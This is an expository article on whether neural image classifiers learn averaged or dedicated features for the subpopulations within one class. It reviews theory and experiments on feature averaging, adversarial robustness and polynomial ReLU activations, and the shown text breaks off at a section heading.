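# Whether a classifier learns separate features for the subpopulations within one class

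## The question and three meanings of "separate"

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The labels are usually coarser than the things in the pictures. For example, "dog" covers poodles and wolfhounds, and "airplane" covers a jet at a gate and a biplane seen from below. Distinct kinds of input that share a label are called subpopulations (some papers say subclasses or clusters). Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which receive the label during training but no information about the subpopulation. A network may still learn a separate detector for each subpopulation, or it may learn a detector for the whole class that does not distinguish poodles from wolfhounds.

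Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) built an extreme case in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into five pairs. Airplanes and dogs shared one label, for example, and automobiles and frogs shared another. The classes were paired by index number, so the pairs have no meaning. If a network trained on the five labels gets nearly every airplane and dog right, what has it learned?

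The classifier could have found a shared cue that airplanes and dogs have and the other classes, such as frogs and ships, lack. Such a cue is hard to think of, but it need not be visible to a person. The classifier could also have learned an average, a single template that is half airplane and half dog and overlaps well enough with either. Or it could have learned an "or", with one detector for airplanes, another for dogs, and a rule that gives the label when either responds. *Zoom In*, an article that traces the connections between neurons in image classifiers, describes networks that do learn an "or", detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then joining the two.

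### What a classifier computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the list of numbers $x$ that comes from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't:

$$\text{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle + b), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

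Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant (the bias), and $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum. The sum is large when $x$ lines up with $w$, so we can roughly think of $w$ as a template and the output as the strength of the match.

For a given input, the outputs of all the neurons in a layer form that layer's representation of the input, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The last-layer representation is the one just before the final step. In that step, the network computes a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Whatever the network has learned about airplanes and dogs can affect the predicted label only through these scores.

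Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and changes them a little at a time so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the training labels. With $\theta$ for all the weights and biases together, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ for the slope of the loss, one step of this gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

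The training loss contains no term for subpopulations. A network can lower it by learning a cue that all the subpopulations share, an average of their features, or an "or" that responds to any one of them, so which of these it learns depends on gradient descent. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent learns the average in one simple setting.

### Separable, dedicated, relied upon

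Someone who asks whether a network "separates" airplanes from dogs may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

"Separate" may mean separable, so that an observer with access to the representation can tell the subpopulations apart. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on subpopulation labels to predict an input's subpopulation from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple for its success to be good evidence of separability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by exploiting noise, and they recommend comparing against probes trained on random representations.

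"Separate" may mean that the network has dedicated features. A feature here is a neuron, or a direction in the representation (a fixed weighted sum of neurons), that responds to some property of the input. A dedicated feature responds to only one of the class's subpopulations. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, also requiring that changing its activity changes the network's behaviour.

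That extra requirement, that the class decision depends on the dedicated features, is better treated as the third meaning of "separate". When it holds, removing the dog feature lowers the merged class's score for dogs.

If a decision depends on dedicated features, those features must exist, and if a dedicated feature exists, the subpopulations are separable, because an observer can tell them apart by looking at that feature alone. Neither converse holds. Three toy networks illustrate this, each with two neurons in the last layer, whose outputs are $n_1$ and $n_2$.

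| Network | Airplane gives $(n_1, n_2)$ | Dog gives $(n_1, n_2)$ | Score of the merged class | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | $(n_1+n_2)/3$ | Separable; no dedicated neuron |
| Idle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | $n_1$ | Separable; a dedicated dog neuron that the score leaves out |
| Either-or | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | $n_1+n_2$ | Separable; a dedicated neuron for each kind; the score depends on both |

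In the mixed network, both neurons respond to both kinds, but comparing their outputs to see which is larger sorts the pictures perfectly. In the idle network, $n_2$ detects dogs perfectly but has a weight of zero, so setting its output to zero changes no label. In the either-or network, setting $n_2$ to zero removes every dog's score and leaves the airplanes' scores unchanged.

An airplane and a dog both score exactly 1 in all three networks. Because the networks give the same scores on ordinary pictures, good accuracy on the merged class is little evidence of whether a network has learned separate features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with actual networks. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one network draws one picture, and the whole behaviour of each neuron is also a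 picture that a person can inspect. A network from an open-ended evolutionary search and a network from ordinary gradient descent drew the same skull, but their internals were radically different. The task is tiny, but it shows that networks with the same output can have different internals.

### Neurons or directions

The mixed network has a catch. The weighted sum $2n_1 - n_2$ comes to 3 for airplanes and 0 for dogs, which makes it a dedicated airplane direction, and $2n_2 - n_1$ does the same for dogs. The class score is even proportional to the sum of the two. If every direction counts as a feature, then, the mixed network has everything the either-or network has, and "dedicated" comes close to meaning no more than "separable to a simple observer". (Not quite: if an airplane gave (1, 1) and a dog (2, 2), an observer could sort them by strength, but no weighted sum would respond to one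 and stay at zero for the other.)

A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on network internals, borrows terms from neuroscience to distinguish a local code, in which each thing has its own neuron, from a distributed code, in which each thing is spread over several. Trained networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a representation than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Either way, a researcher who inspects neurons one by one can miss a dog feature that is spread across many of them.

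But there is also a reason to single out neurons, at least in a layer that uses ReLU. The cut-off at zero acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes matter to the computation in a way that other directions do not. In the toy mixed network, the first neuron's template is two parts airplane pattern to one part dog pattern, the second's is the reverse, and the two patterns do not overlap. Subtracting one part of the dog pattern from an airplane picture with no dog in it lowers the first neuron from 2 to 1. The second would fall from 1 to −1, but the cut-off stops it at 0, and the score drops from 1 to a third. In the either-or network, the same change pushes the dog neuron below zero, the cut-off sets it to 0, and the airplane still scores 1. The two networks therefore give the same score on every ordinary picture but different scores on altered ones.

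### Having a feature and using it

Evidence of dependence has to come from intervention. One technique, amnesic probing, finds the direction $w$ that a probe uses, removes that component from the representation $h$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and measures what happens to the network's output. Another, activation patching, copies the component from one input's representation into another's. A large drop after removal shows that the information mattered. No drop is harder to read, as Barez and colleagues warn, since a redundant copy elsewhere may carry the decision. A probe without any intervention shows only that information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where probes have recovered the correct answer from the activations behind a wrong one.

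Something like the idle network turns up in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background (water or land) matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy was 73.8% on the worst group of test pictures, where bird and background disagree. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7% on its worse bird type, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had learned good features for birds, but its final weights favoured the background. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set where bird and background were unrelated, greatly reduced the problem.

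These networks had started from weights trained on a much larger image collection, so they may already have had the bird features. A second experiment therefore trained networks from scratch. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above something harder to recognise, and in training the digit always agreed with the label. The networks scored 0% on the worst group of pictures whose halves disagreed. Yet a simple probe could identify the lower half from the representation with high accuracy when it showed other digits or clothing. The probe was much less accurate when the lower half showed cars and trucks, so a feature that isn't needed can also fail to form properly. Birds and backgrounds are not subpopulations, and a probe alone shows only that features are separable. However, *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that the simple and harder features can occupy distinct subnetworks, which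 is closer to a dedicated neuron with little weight on it.

### Why robustness bears on the question

Subtracting a dog from an airplane picture is a crude version of a well-known attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, and that the classifier nevertheless gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence into a single objective:

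$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The pair $(x, y)$ is a picture and its label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to each pixel, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. $L$ is the loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on one example. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the trainer changes each picture's pixels over several small steps that raise the loss, bringing the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each step. The trainer then uses the changed picture and its original label for an ordinary step of gradient descent on the weights. This is adversarial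 training, and a network that still classifies correctly under such attacks is a robust classifier.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to classify unaltered pictures correctly, because the boundary between classes can be far more complicated. This fits the idea that robustness favours separate features, since an "or" over many subpopulations takes more neurons than one average, but it is not evidence about subpopulations themselves.

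*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ from pictures to numbers. With two classes written as $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of the picture, so that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)]$ is also positive ($\inf$ stands for the lowest value an attacker can reach). Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. They help on ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make them mislead the classifier.

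To show that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 63.3% when the false labels were random, and 43.7% when all pictures of a class got the same false label, which made their visible content misleading. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The invisible changes must have carried a good deal of true information about the classes.

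Researchers dispute how far this explains adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are useful, arguing that useful features should support good representations by themselves. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks use no feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The airplane and dog example needs only the weaker claim that a standard classifier can base its decision on patterns that a small perturbation erases, while a robust classifier cannot. Adversarial training should therefore rule out faint cues that airplanes and dogs happen to share. The sturdy patterns that remain, such as wings and fuselages for airplanes and muzzles and fur for dogs, have little in common, so a network that has to use them has some reason to keep them apart.

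That is an argument by elimination, and it has gaps. A large, plain cue that the subpopulations share, such as a typical background, would survive adversarial training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose. If so, a standard classifier may already have a dog-specific feature that adversarial training would remove. The adversarial training objective also depends only on the network's output, so a fragile feature with no weight in the class score does not increase the loss. Adversarial training therefore acts directly on the features the decision relies on, and only indirectly on the features the representation contains.

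## Proofs that ordinary training averages the subpopulations

To prove what gradient descent learns, theorists need data simple enough to follow through every training step. For classes with several subpopulations they have settled on a mixture of clusters. An input is a list of $d$ numbers. There are $k$ clusters, one for each subpopulation, and cluster $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$. The clusters in a set $J_+$ carry the label $+1$ and the remaining ones, $J_-$, carry $-1$. To make an example, pick a cluster at random, take its centre and add noise:

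$$x = \mu_j + \xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0, I_d),\qquad y=+1 \text{ if } j\in J_+,\quad y=-1 \text{ if } j\in J_-.$$

The noise $\xi$ adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 to each of the $d$ numbers. Every centre has length $\sqrt d$, and any two centres are orthogonal. During training, the network receives $x$ and $y$ but not $j$.

The noise is about as long as the centre, but it spreads over all $d$ directions, so it has little length along any one of them. For example, when $d=3072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), the weighted sum $\langle\mu_j,x\rangle$ is close to 3072 for an input from cluster $j$ and typically within about 55 of zero for an input from another cluster. Anyone who has the centres can therefore easily tell the clusters apart.

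The network has two layers, with $m$ neurons that count towards the positive class and $m$ that count against it:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m \text{ReLU}(\langle w_{+,r},x\rangle+b_{+,r})-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m \text{ReLU}(\langle w_{-,r},x\rangle+b_{-,r}).$$

It predicts the positive class when $f(x)$ is positive.

### Two networks that get the labels right

One solution averages. Let $\mu_+$ be the mean of the positive centres and $\mu_-$ the mean of the negative ones. The feature-averaging network is

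$$f_{\text{FA}}(x)=|J_+|\,\text{ReLU}(\langle\mu_+,x\rangle)-|J_-|\,\text{ReLU}(\langle\mu_-,x\rangle),$$

where $|J_+|$ is the number of positive clusters. It needs only two neurons. The other solution, the feature-decoupling network, gives every cluster a neuron of its own, with a threshold that keeps the neuron silent on everything else:

$$f_{\text{FD}}(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+}\text{ReLU}\big(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle-\tfrac d2\big)-\sum_{l\in J_-}\text{ReLU}\big(\langle\mu_l,x\rangle-\tfrac d2\big).$$

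This network corresponds to the "or" in the airplane and dog example, and the averaging network corresponds to the template that is half airplane and half dog. Both networks are accurate on ordinary inputs, so their accuracy differs only under attack.

Take ten clusters, five per class, with $d=3072$, and start from an input that sits exactly on a positive centre, $x=\mu_1$, with no noise. The averaging network's positive neuron contributes $\langle\mu_1+\dots+\mu_5,\,\mu_1\rangle=d$, and its negative neuron contributes nothing. Now subtract a fraction $t$ of every positive centre and add the same fraction of every negative one:

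$$\rho=-t\,(\mu_1+\dots+\mu_5)+t\,(\mu_6+\dots+\mu_{10}).$$

All five subtractions lower the positive neuron, to $d-5td$, and all five additions raise the negative neuron, to $5td$. The two are equal at $t=1/10$, where the prediction flips. Since $\rho$ has length $t\sqrt{10d}$, its length at that point is $\sqrt{d/10}\approx 17.5$, or $\sqrt{d/k}$ in general when the classes are balanced. The altered input still has a coefficient of $9/10$ on $\mu_1$. It lies 17.5 from its own centre and about 72 from the nearest centre of the other class.

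For comparison, two centres are $\sqrt{2d}\approx 78.4$ apart. Any classifier gives the midpoint between two centres with opposite labels a single label, which is wrong for one of them, so no classifier can guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than half the distance, about 39.2.

| Direction of the change | Averaging network flips at | One-neuron-per-cluster network flips at |
|---|---|---|
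| Straight towards one opposing centre | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Along the averaged direction | 17.5 | 87.6 |

(The one-neuron-per-cluster network does have a softer spot. Subtracting half of $\mu_1$, a change of length 27.7, silences its neurons altogether and leaves a score of zero, a tie. To push the score to the wrong side takes 39.2.)

Random noise does not do this damage, even though it is three times as long as the attack, because it moves an input by only about 1 along any given direction, while the attack has to move it by 17.5. A network can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on noisy data and still fail under a small adversarial change. The ratio of 39.2 to 17.5 is $\sqrt{k/2}$, which grows with the number of subpopulations and equals 1 when each class has a single cluster.

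### From fragile networks to averaged neurons

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied a version in which every training input is in effect its own cluster. They assumed that all inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal to one another, and they analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their starting point was an existing theorem. Once gradient flow gets every training example right, the direction of the weights converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

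$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

In words, training drifts towards small weights that still put each example on the correct side by a fixed amount. In a classifier that is a single weighted sum, this gives the most robust solution available. With a hidden layer it doesn't, and a short calculation with the five positive centres suggests why. If we ignore the biases, giving each centre a score of 1 takes a total squared weight of $10/\sqrt d$ with five dedicated neurons. The fragile network, which uses one neuron that points along the average, needs only $2\sqrt5/\sqrt d\approx 4.5/\sqrt d$, because all five centres share that neuron.

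That calculation compares only two candidates, and gradient flow need not reach the smallest weights. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width. If the classes are reasonably balanced, a single vector proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, flips the network's predictions on all $n$ training examples when added to the negative ones and subtracted from the positive ones. Yet a network with one neuron per example can withstand changes of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem's main restriction is that $n$ must be at most about a third of $d$, even with orthogonal inputs. In their experiments, though, the same small vector changed almost all predicted labels on datasets much larger than the input dimension, and widening the network made no difference.

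Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed that restriction by using Gaussian clusters, where only the centres need to be nearly orthogonal. They also proved their results for new inputs rather than the training set. With at least about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, every network that meets the first-order conditions classifies new inputs correctly, but one vector along the signed sum of the centres, of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, flips nearly all of those classifications. The vector depends on the data distribution, not on the input or the trained network, which matches the observation that adversarial changes often carry over from one network to another. They explain the vulnerability by showing that, near a given input, the trained network responds to changes along all $k$ centres, much as a single weighted sum would, whereas the one-neuron-per-cluster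 network responds only to changes along one centre.

The result of Frei and colleagues holds from any initialisation, provided that the training loss falls below $1/n$ at some time. Even a network initialised as the robust network would satisfy that condition, so with enough further training it would reach a fragile solution, though convergence to the limit can be extremely slow.

Neither result shows what the individual neurons have learned. A network can be fragile along the averaged direction even if its neurons do not average the clusters. Suppose that each cluster had its own neuron but the neurons had no thresholds. In the noise-free example, the same attack would lower the one active positive neuron to $d(1-t)$ and switch on all five negative neurons, which together contribute $5td$. The prediction would flip when the attack reached length 29.2. For large $k$, the required length would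 be about $2\sqrt{d/k}$, the same order as for the averaging network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that the weights themselves converge to averages, and Li and colleagues then proved a version of the conjecture.

Li and colleagues keep the second layer fixed at $\pm1/m$, train the first layer by ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss, and follow the weights step by step. Write $s$ for the side a neuron is on, positive or negative, and $r$ for its position among the neurons on that side. After $T$ steps, with probability approaching 1 as the problem grows, every neuron satisfies

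$$\Big\lVert\, w_{s,r}-\lambda\sum_{j\in J_s}\frac{\mu_j}{\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2}\,\Big\rVert\le o\big(d^{-1/2}\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the same for all neurons on both sides. As $d$ grows, the right-hand side becomes negligible next to the sum, and so do the biases. Each neuron's weights therefore approach a multiple of the average of all its class's centres, and the trained network computes nearly a constant multiple of $f_{\text{FA}}$. Its accuracy is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but nearly zero under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

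This network does not learn separate features in either of the two senses that concern dedicated features, and to a first approximation it fails the third sense, separability, as well. All the positive neurons have the same template, so inputs from every positive cluster produce the same pattern of hidden-layer outputs, with one common value for the positive neurons and almost zero for the negative ones. Comparing neurons sorted the pictures in the toy mixed network, but here it yields only the small differences that the theorem allows, so the hidden layer discards the subpopulation information that is clear in the input.

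### How the averages form

The proof starts from very small random weights. The network's output is close to zero for every input, so all examples have nearly the same influence on the first update. Each neuron is "on" (gives a positive output) for some inputs and off for others, more or less by chance.

Li and colleagues show that every neuron starts out on for at least $n/(3km^2)$ training inputs from each of the $k$ clusters. This is because the noise vector is as long as the cluster centre, so it can outweigh an unlucky initial alignment between the neuron and the centre. The first step of gradient descent moves a positive neuron towards the positive inputs it is on for and away from the negative ones. These inputs include a few from each positive cluster, so the neuron gains a component along every positive centre. The step is large compared with the initial weights, so after it every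 positive neuron is on for every positive training input, and every negative neuron is on for every negative one.

From that moment the ReLU no longer distinguishes among the subpopulations of a class. The update can be tracked through the coefficient $\lambda_j$ of each centre in a neuron's weights, which is roughly the output that the neuron gives on cluster $j$. For a centre of the neuron's own class,

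$$\lambda_j^{(t+1)}=\lambda_j^{(t)}+\frac{\eta d}{nm}\sum_{i\in I_j} g_i^{(t)},\qquad g_i^{(t)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(y_i f(x_i)\big)}.$$

Here $I_j$ is the set of training inputs from cluster $j$, and $g_i$ measures how much example $i$ contributes to the gradient. The value of $g_i$ is near one half at the start of training and shrinks as the example's score improves.

This rule keeps the coefficients within a class balanced. If the network gives inputs from cluster 3 lower scores than those from cluster 1, then $g_i$ is larger for cluster 3, so its coefficient grows faster and catches up. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between any two training examples' scores stays small throughout training, so the coefficients within a class stay nearly equal while growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A neuron with equal coefficients on all the centres of a class has learned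 their average. Inputs from the opposite class push their own coefficients slightly below zero, which switches the neuron off for those inputs, and their coefficients then stop falling.

Nothing in this account makes a neuron specialise, because every neuron on a side receives nearly the same updates. Different initial weights can change that. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, analysed training inputs that are exactly orthogonal to each other, with numerical targets, squared-error loss and initial weights that shrink towards zero. In their setting, an input has no effect on a neuron that is off for it. Each neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the points that it was on for at the start, that have targets of the matching sign, and that the network has not yet fitted. It stays tiny for a long time, then grows abruptly and fits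 all those points together. When six neurons were trained on 64 points, this produced a series of sudden drops in the loss. A random starting direction is on for about half the points, so neurons neither specialise fully nor average over the whole class, but average over a random part of it. Li and colleagues' full averages therefore depend partly on the noise, which turns each neuron on for some points in every cluster.

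### The matching experiments

Li and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with the same sizes as the worked example, with ten clusters, five per class, 3072 dimensions and 1000 training inputs. The network had five neurons on each side. They measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron's weights and each centre (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal). A perfect average of five orthogonal centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each of them. After training on the two class labels, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its own class and clearly lower ones with the other five. After training on the ten cluster labels, each neuron's weights closely matched a different centre, as a companion theorem predicts.

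Li and colleagues found that averaging still occurred when they increased the data to as many as 50,000 inputs, when they halved or doubled the size of the centres relative to the noise, and when they let the lengths of the centres range from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length. The result did depend on the starting weights and the learning rate, and they conclude that both have to be small for averaging to occur.

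For images they used CIFAR-10, merging the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) into one label and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) into the other. They took a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, pre-trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network like the one in the theorem, with 30 hidden neurons, and trained only these two new layers. The centre $\mu_i$ of a class was the mean of the ResNet's representations of that class's pictures. With two labels, the weights again had nearly equal cosines with the five class centres on their side. With ten labels, the match between weights and centres was again close to diagonal.

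How much this experiment adds depends on which labels the ResNet was pre-trained on, which Li and colleagues don't state. They probably used all ten, since they describe the normal ten-way task as the CIFAR-10 task and chose the width of the new layers to preserve the pre-trained model's accuracy. If so, the representation had already separated airplanes from birds before the two-label training began. Long training on ten labels also tends to gather each class's representations around a single point and spread the ten points evenly. This tendency, known as neural collapse, produces much of the cluster structure that the theorem assumes. In that case, the experiment shows that a small classifier on top of well-separated features averages them, but not whether a whole network trained from the start on two labels would form separate features in its earlier layers.

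A variant avoids CIFAR-10's labels by taking the representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions. Captions name airplanes and cats, so this extractor also learned from information beyond the two labels. Another problem is how Li and colleagues measured the weights. They sorted the neurons on each side into five groups and compared each group's mean weights with the class centres. With the ResNet, each group had three neurons. If each neuron were dedicated to one class, a group could match at most three of the five classes, so an even match to all five does point to averaging. In the CLIP variant, each side had 500 neurons, so each group had a hundred. If those hundred neurons were each dedicated to one class and spread across all five, their mean would look like an average even though no single neuron averaged the classes.

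### Which assumptions carry the weight

Some of the theorem's conditions seem to be there only to simplify the proof. Frei and colleagues train both layers and still get fragile networks, so fixing the second layer probably does not cause the fragility, although they do not show that each neuron averages the subpopulations. The theorem's prediction also held in synthetic tests where the centres had unequal lengths. Li and colleagues also present a looser version with a larger learning rate and larger initial weights, in which the coefficients within a class agree up to a constant factor instead of being nearly equal.

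The proof requires the input dimension $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, so with a constant of one, ten clusters would need inputs of ten billion numbers. This requirement comes from the balancing argument, which must show that all the training examples' scores stay close together and uses a pessimistic bound on the interference between clusters. The first training step needs $d$ to be only of order $k^6$, up to logarithms, and even that bound is loose. At the sizes of the synthetic experiment, the guaranteed pull from a neuron's own cluster is about 0.7, while the interference from the others could be as high as 1200 in the same units. Averaging appeared anyway, so the true requirement must be far milder. The fragility guarantee is also loose. For balanced classes, the attack in the proof has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$, which is 70 in the worked example and longer than the 39.2 that defeats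 any classifier. The proved bound shows a real weakness only when there are more than 32 clusters. For ten clusters, the case for an attack length of 17.5 rests on the averaging network itself and on the experiments that find trained weights close to it.

Orthogonality looks like the most doubtful assumption for images, and the tests barely relaxed it. Li and colleagues raised the cosine between centres only to 0.009. Frei and colleagues' condition is no looser, since for ten clusters it limits the cosine to about 0.01 even before allowing for noise. Poodles and wolfhounds overlap far more than that. Such overlap within a class would probably strengthen the case for one shared detector, since the features the subpopulations share could be enough to predict the label. Overlap between classes can weaken that case. In the CIFAR-10 split, cats and dogs are in opposite classes, and a dog resembles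 a cat more than it resembles a truck.

Frei and colleagues show that under their assumptions a single weighted sum, $\langle\sum_j y_j\mu_j,\,x\rangle$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ is its label, already classifies nearly every input correctly. Averaging works because of how their model arranges the clusters. Suppose instead that the positive class consisted of two clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the negative class of two centred at $\nu$ and $-\nu$, with $\mu$ and $\nu$ orthogonal. Both class averages would be zero, so the averaging network would output zero everywhere, and any network that fitted the labels would have to treat the two halves of each class differently. Raw pixels are closer to this case than to the model, since no weighted sum of pixel values separates photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles well. The last layers of a trained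 network are closer to the model, because the classes are already easy to separate there.

The clusters are also an idealisation, since a picture of an airplane is not a fixed template plus independent noise in every pixel. In a real network, the earlier layers have to produce something like clusters before a layer like the one in the theorem can average them, and a two-layer proof does not cover that stage. The model also leaves only the class label to learn within a cluster. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) instead gives each cluster its own direction that predicts the output, and proves that the neurons specialise.

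## Conditions under which neurons specialise to one subpopulation

The slope of the ReLU is 1 everywhere above zero, so if airplanes and dogs share a label, training pushes a neuron equally toward both, even when it responds strongly to airplanes and only weakly to dogs. For neurons to specialise, something has to make this push unequal. A different activation function, finer labels, or a task that treats the subpopulations differently can do this. Starting weights also matter, though the proofs about them are harder to compare.

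### A steeper activation function

The conjecture in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that ReLU neurons converge to class averages has a counterpart. Min and Vidal also predicted that neurons would learn the individual cluster centres, from the same two class labels, if the network used what they call a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. A pReLU neuron with weights $w$ outputs

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(\langle w,x\rangle)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}},$$

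where the exponent $p$ is at least 1, and $p=1$ gives back the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1 this equals

$$\text{ReLU}(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\cos^{p-1}(w,x),$$

which is the ReLU output, shrunk according to the angle between the input and the weights. At 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, a neuron with $p=3$ outputs a quarter of what a ReLU neuron would.

The penalty changes which way a neuron turns. When the starting weights are very small, the network's output stays close to zero for a while, and in that phase the neurons change direction much more than they grow. Min and Vidal analysed this phase for training inputs that sit exactly on the centres. A neuron that counts towards the positive class turns towards

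$$\sum_{k:\,\langle w,\mu_k\rangle>0} y_k\;p\,\cos^{p-1}(\mu_k,w)\;\mu_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $y_k=\pm1$ is its class label.

Suppose a neuron is on for two positive centres, with a cosine of 0.8 to one and 0.6 to the other. With $p=1$, both centres get the same weight in the sum, so the neuron turns towards the point halfway between them. With $p=2$, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the neuron's own direction, so it doesn't turn. With $p=3$, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36. This is more uneven than 0.8 to 0.6, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre, which makes the weights more uneven at the next step. An exponent of 2 is therefore the threshold for specialising in this small case.

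Min and Vidal proved a local version of this. A positive neuron whose direction is already close to the class average moves closer to it when $p=1$ and away from it when $p\ge3$. A neuron close to a single centre moves closer to that centre when $p\ge3$. The exponent can't be too large either, because the output and gradient then vanish for any input that is not almost perfectly aligned with the weights. In a simulation with ten clusters in 1000 dimensions, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed only along the two class averages when $p=1$, but covered all ten centres when $p=3$.

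The exponent also makes the trained classifier more robust to attacks. Suppose that every cluster has its own neuron, with no threshold, and that an attack has lowered the correct neuron's output from 1 to 5/6 while raising five neurons of the other class to 1/6 each. With $p=1$ the five add up to 5/6 and the prediction is about to flip. With $p=3$ the correct neuron gives 0.58 and the other five together give only 0.02, because cubing shrinks small outputs proportionally more than large ones. Min and Vidal calculated that the classifier with dedicated pReLU neurons withstands attacks up to $\sqrt2/2$ times the length of a centre, however many clusters there are. In the earlier example with ten clusters, that is 39.2, which is optimal, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network.

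All this still depended on gradient descent finding the dedicated neurons. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that it does for every $p$ above 2 when the data come from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), the model of clusters plus noise. The proof assumes tight clusters that are equally represented in the training data, and small starting weights that are matched in size between the two layers. It uses squared error instead of a classification loss, which makes the late phase of training easier to analyse. The network is trained without cluster labels or adversarial examples. Within this data model, it is the clearest proof that one shared label can produce a dedicated neuron for each subpopulation.

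Other changes to the network didn't have the same effect. In a simulation with twelve positive and eight negative clusters, Min and Vidal also trained a four-layer ReLU network and a two-layer network with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Both were fragile, while the pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible robustness.

The image experiments in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* are much weaker evidence about subpopulations. One set of networks learned whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, so each label covered five digits. Larger pReLU exponents made the networks more robust and spread the hidden layer's outputs over more dimensions, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. pReLU networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where each label covers one digit, so their robustness on images need not come from specialisation.

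### Finer labels

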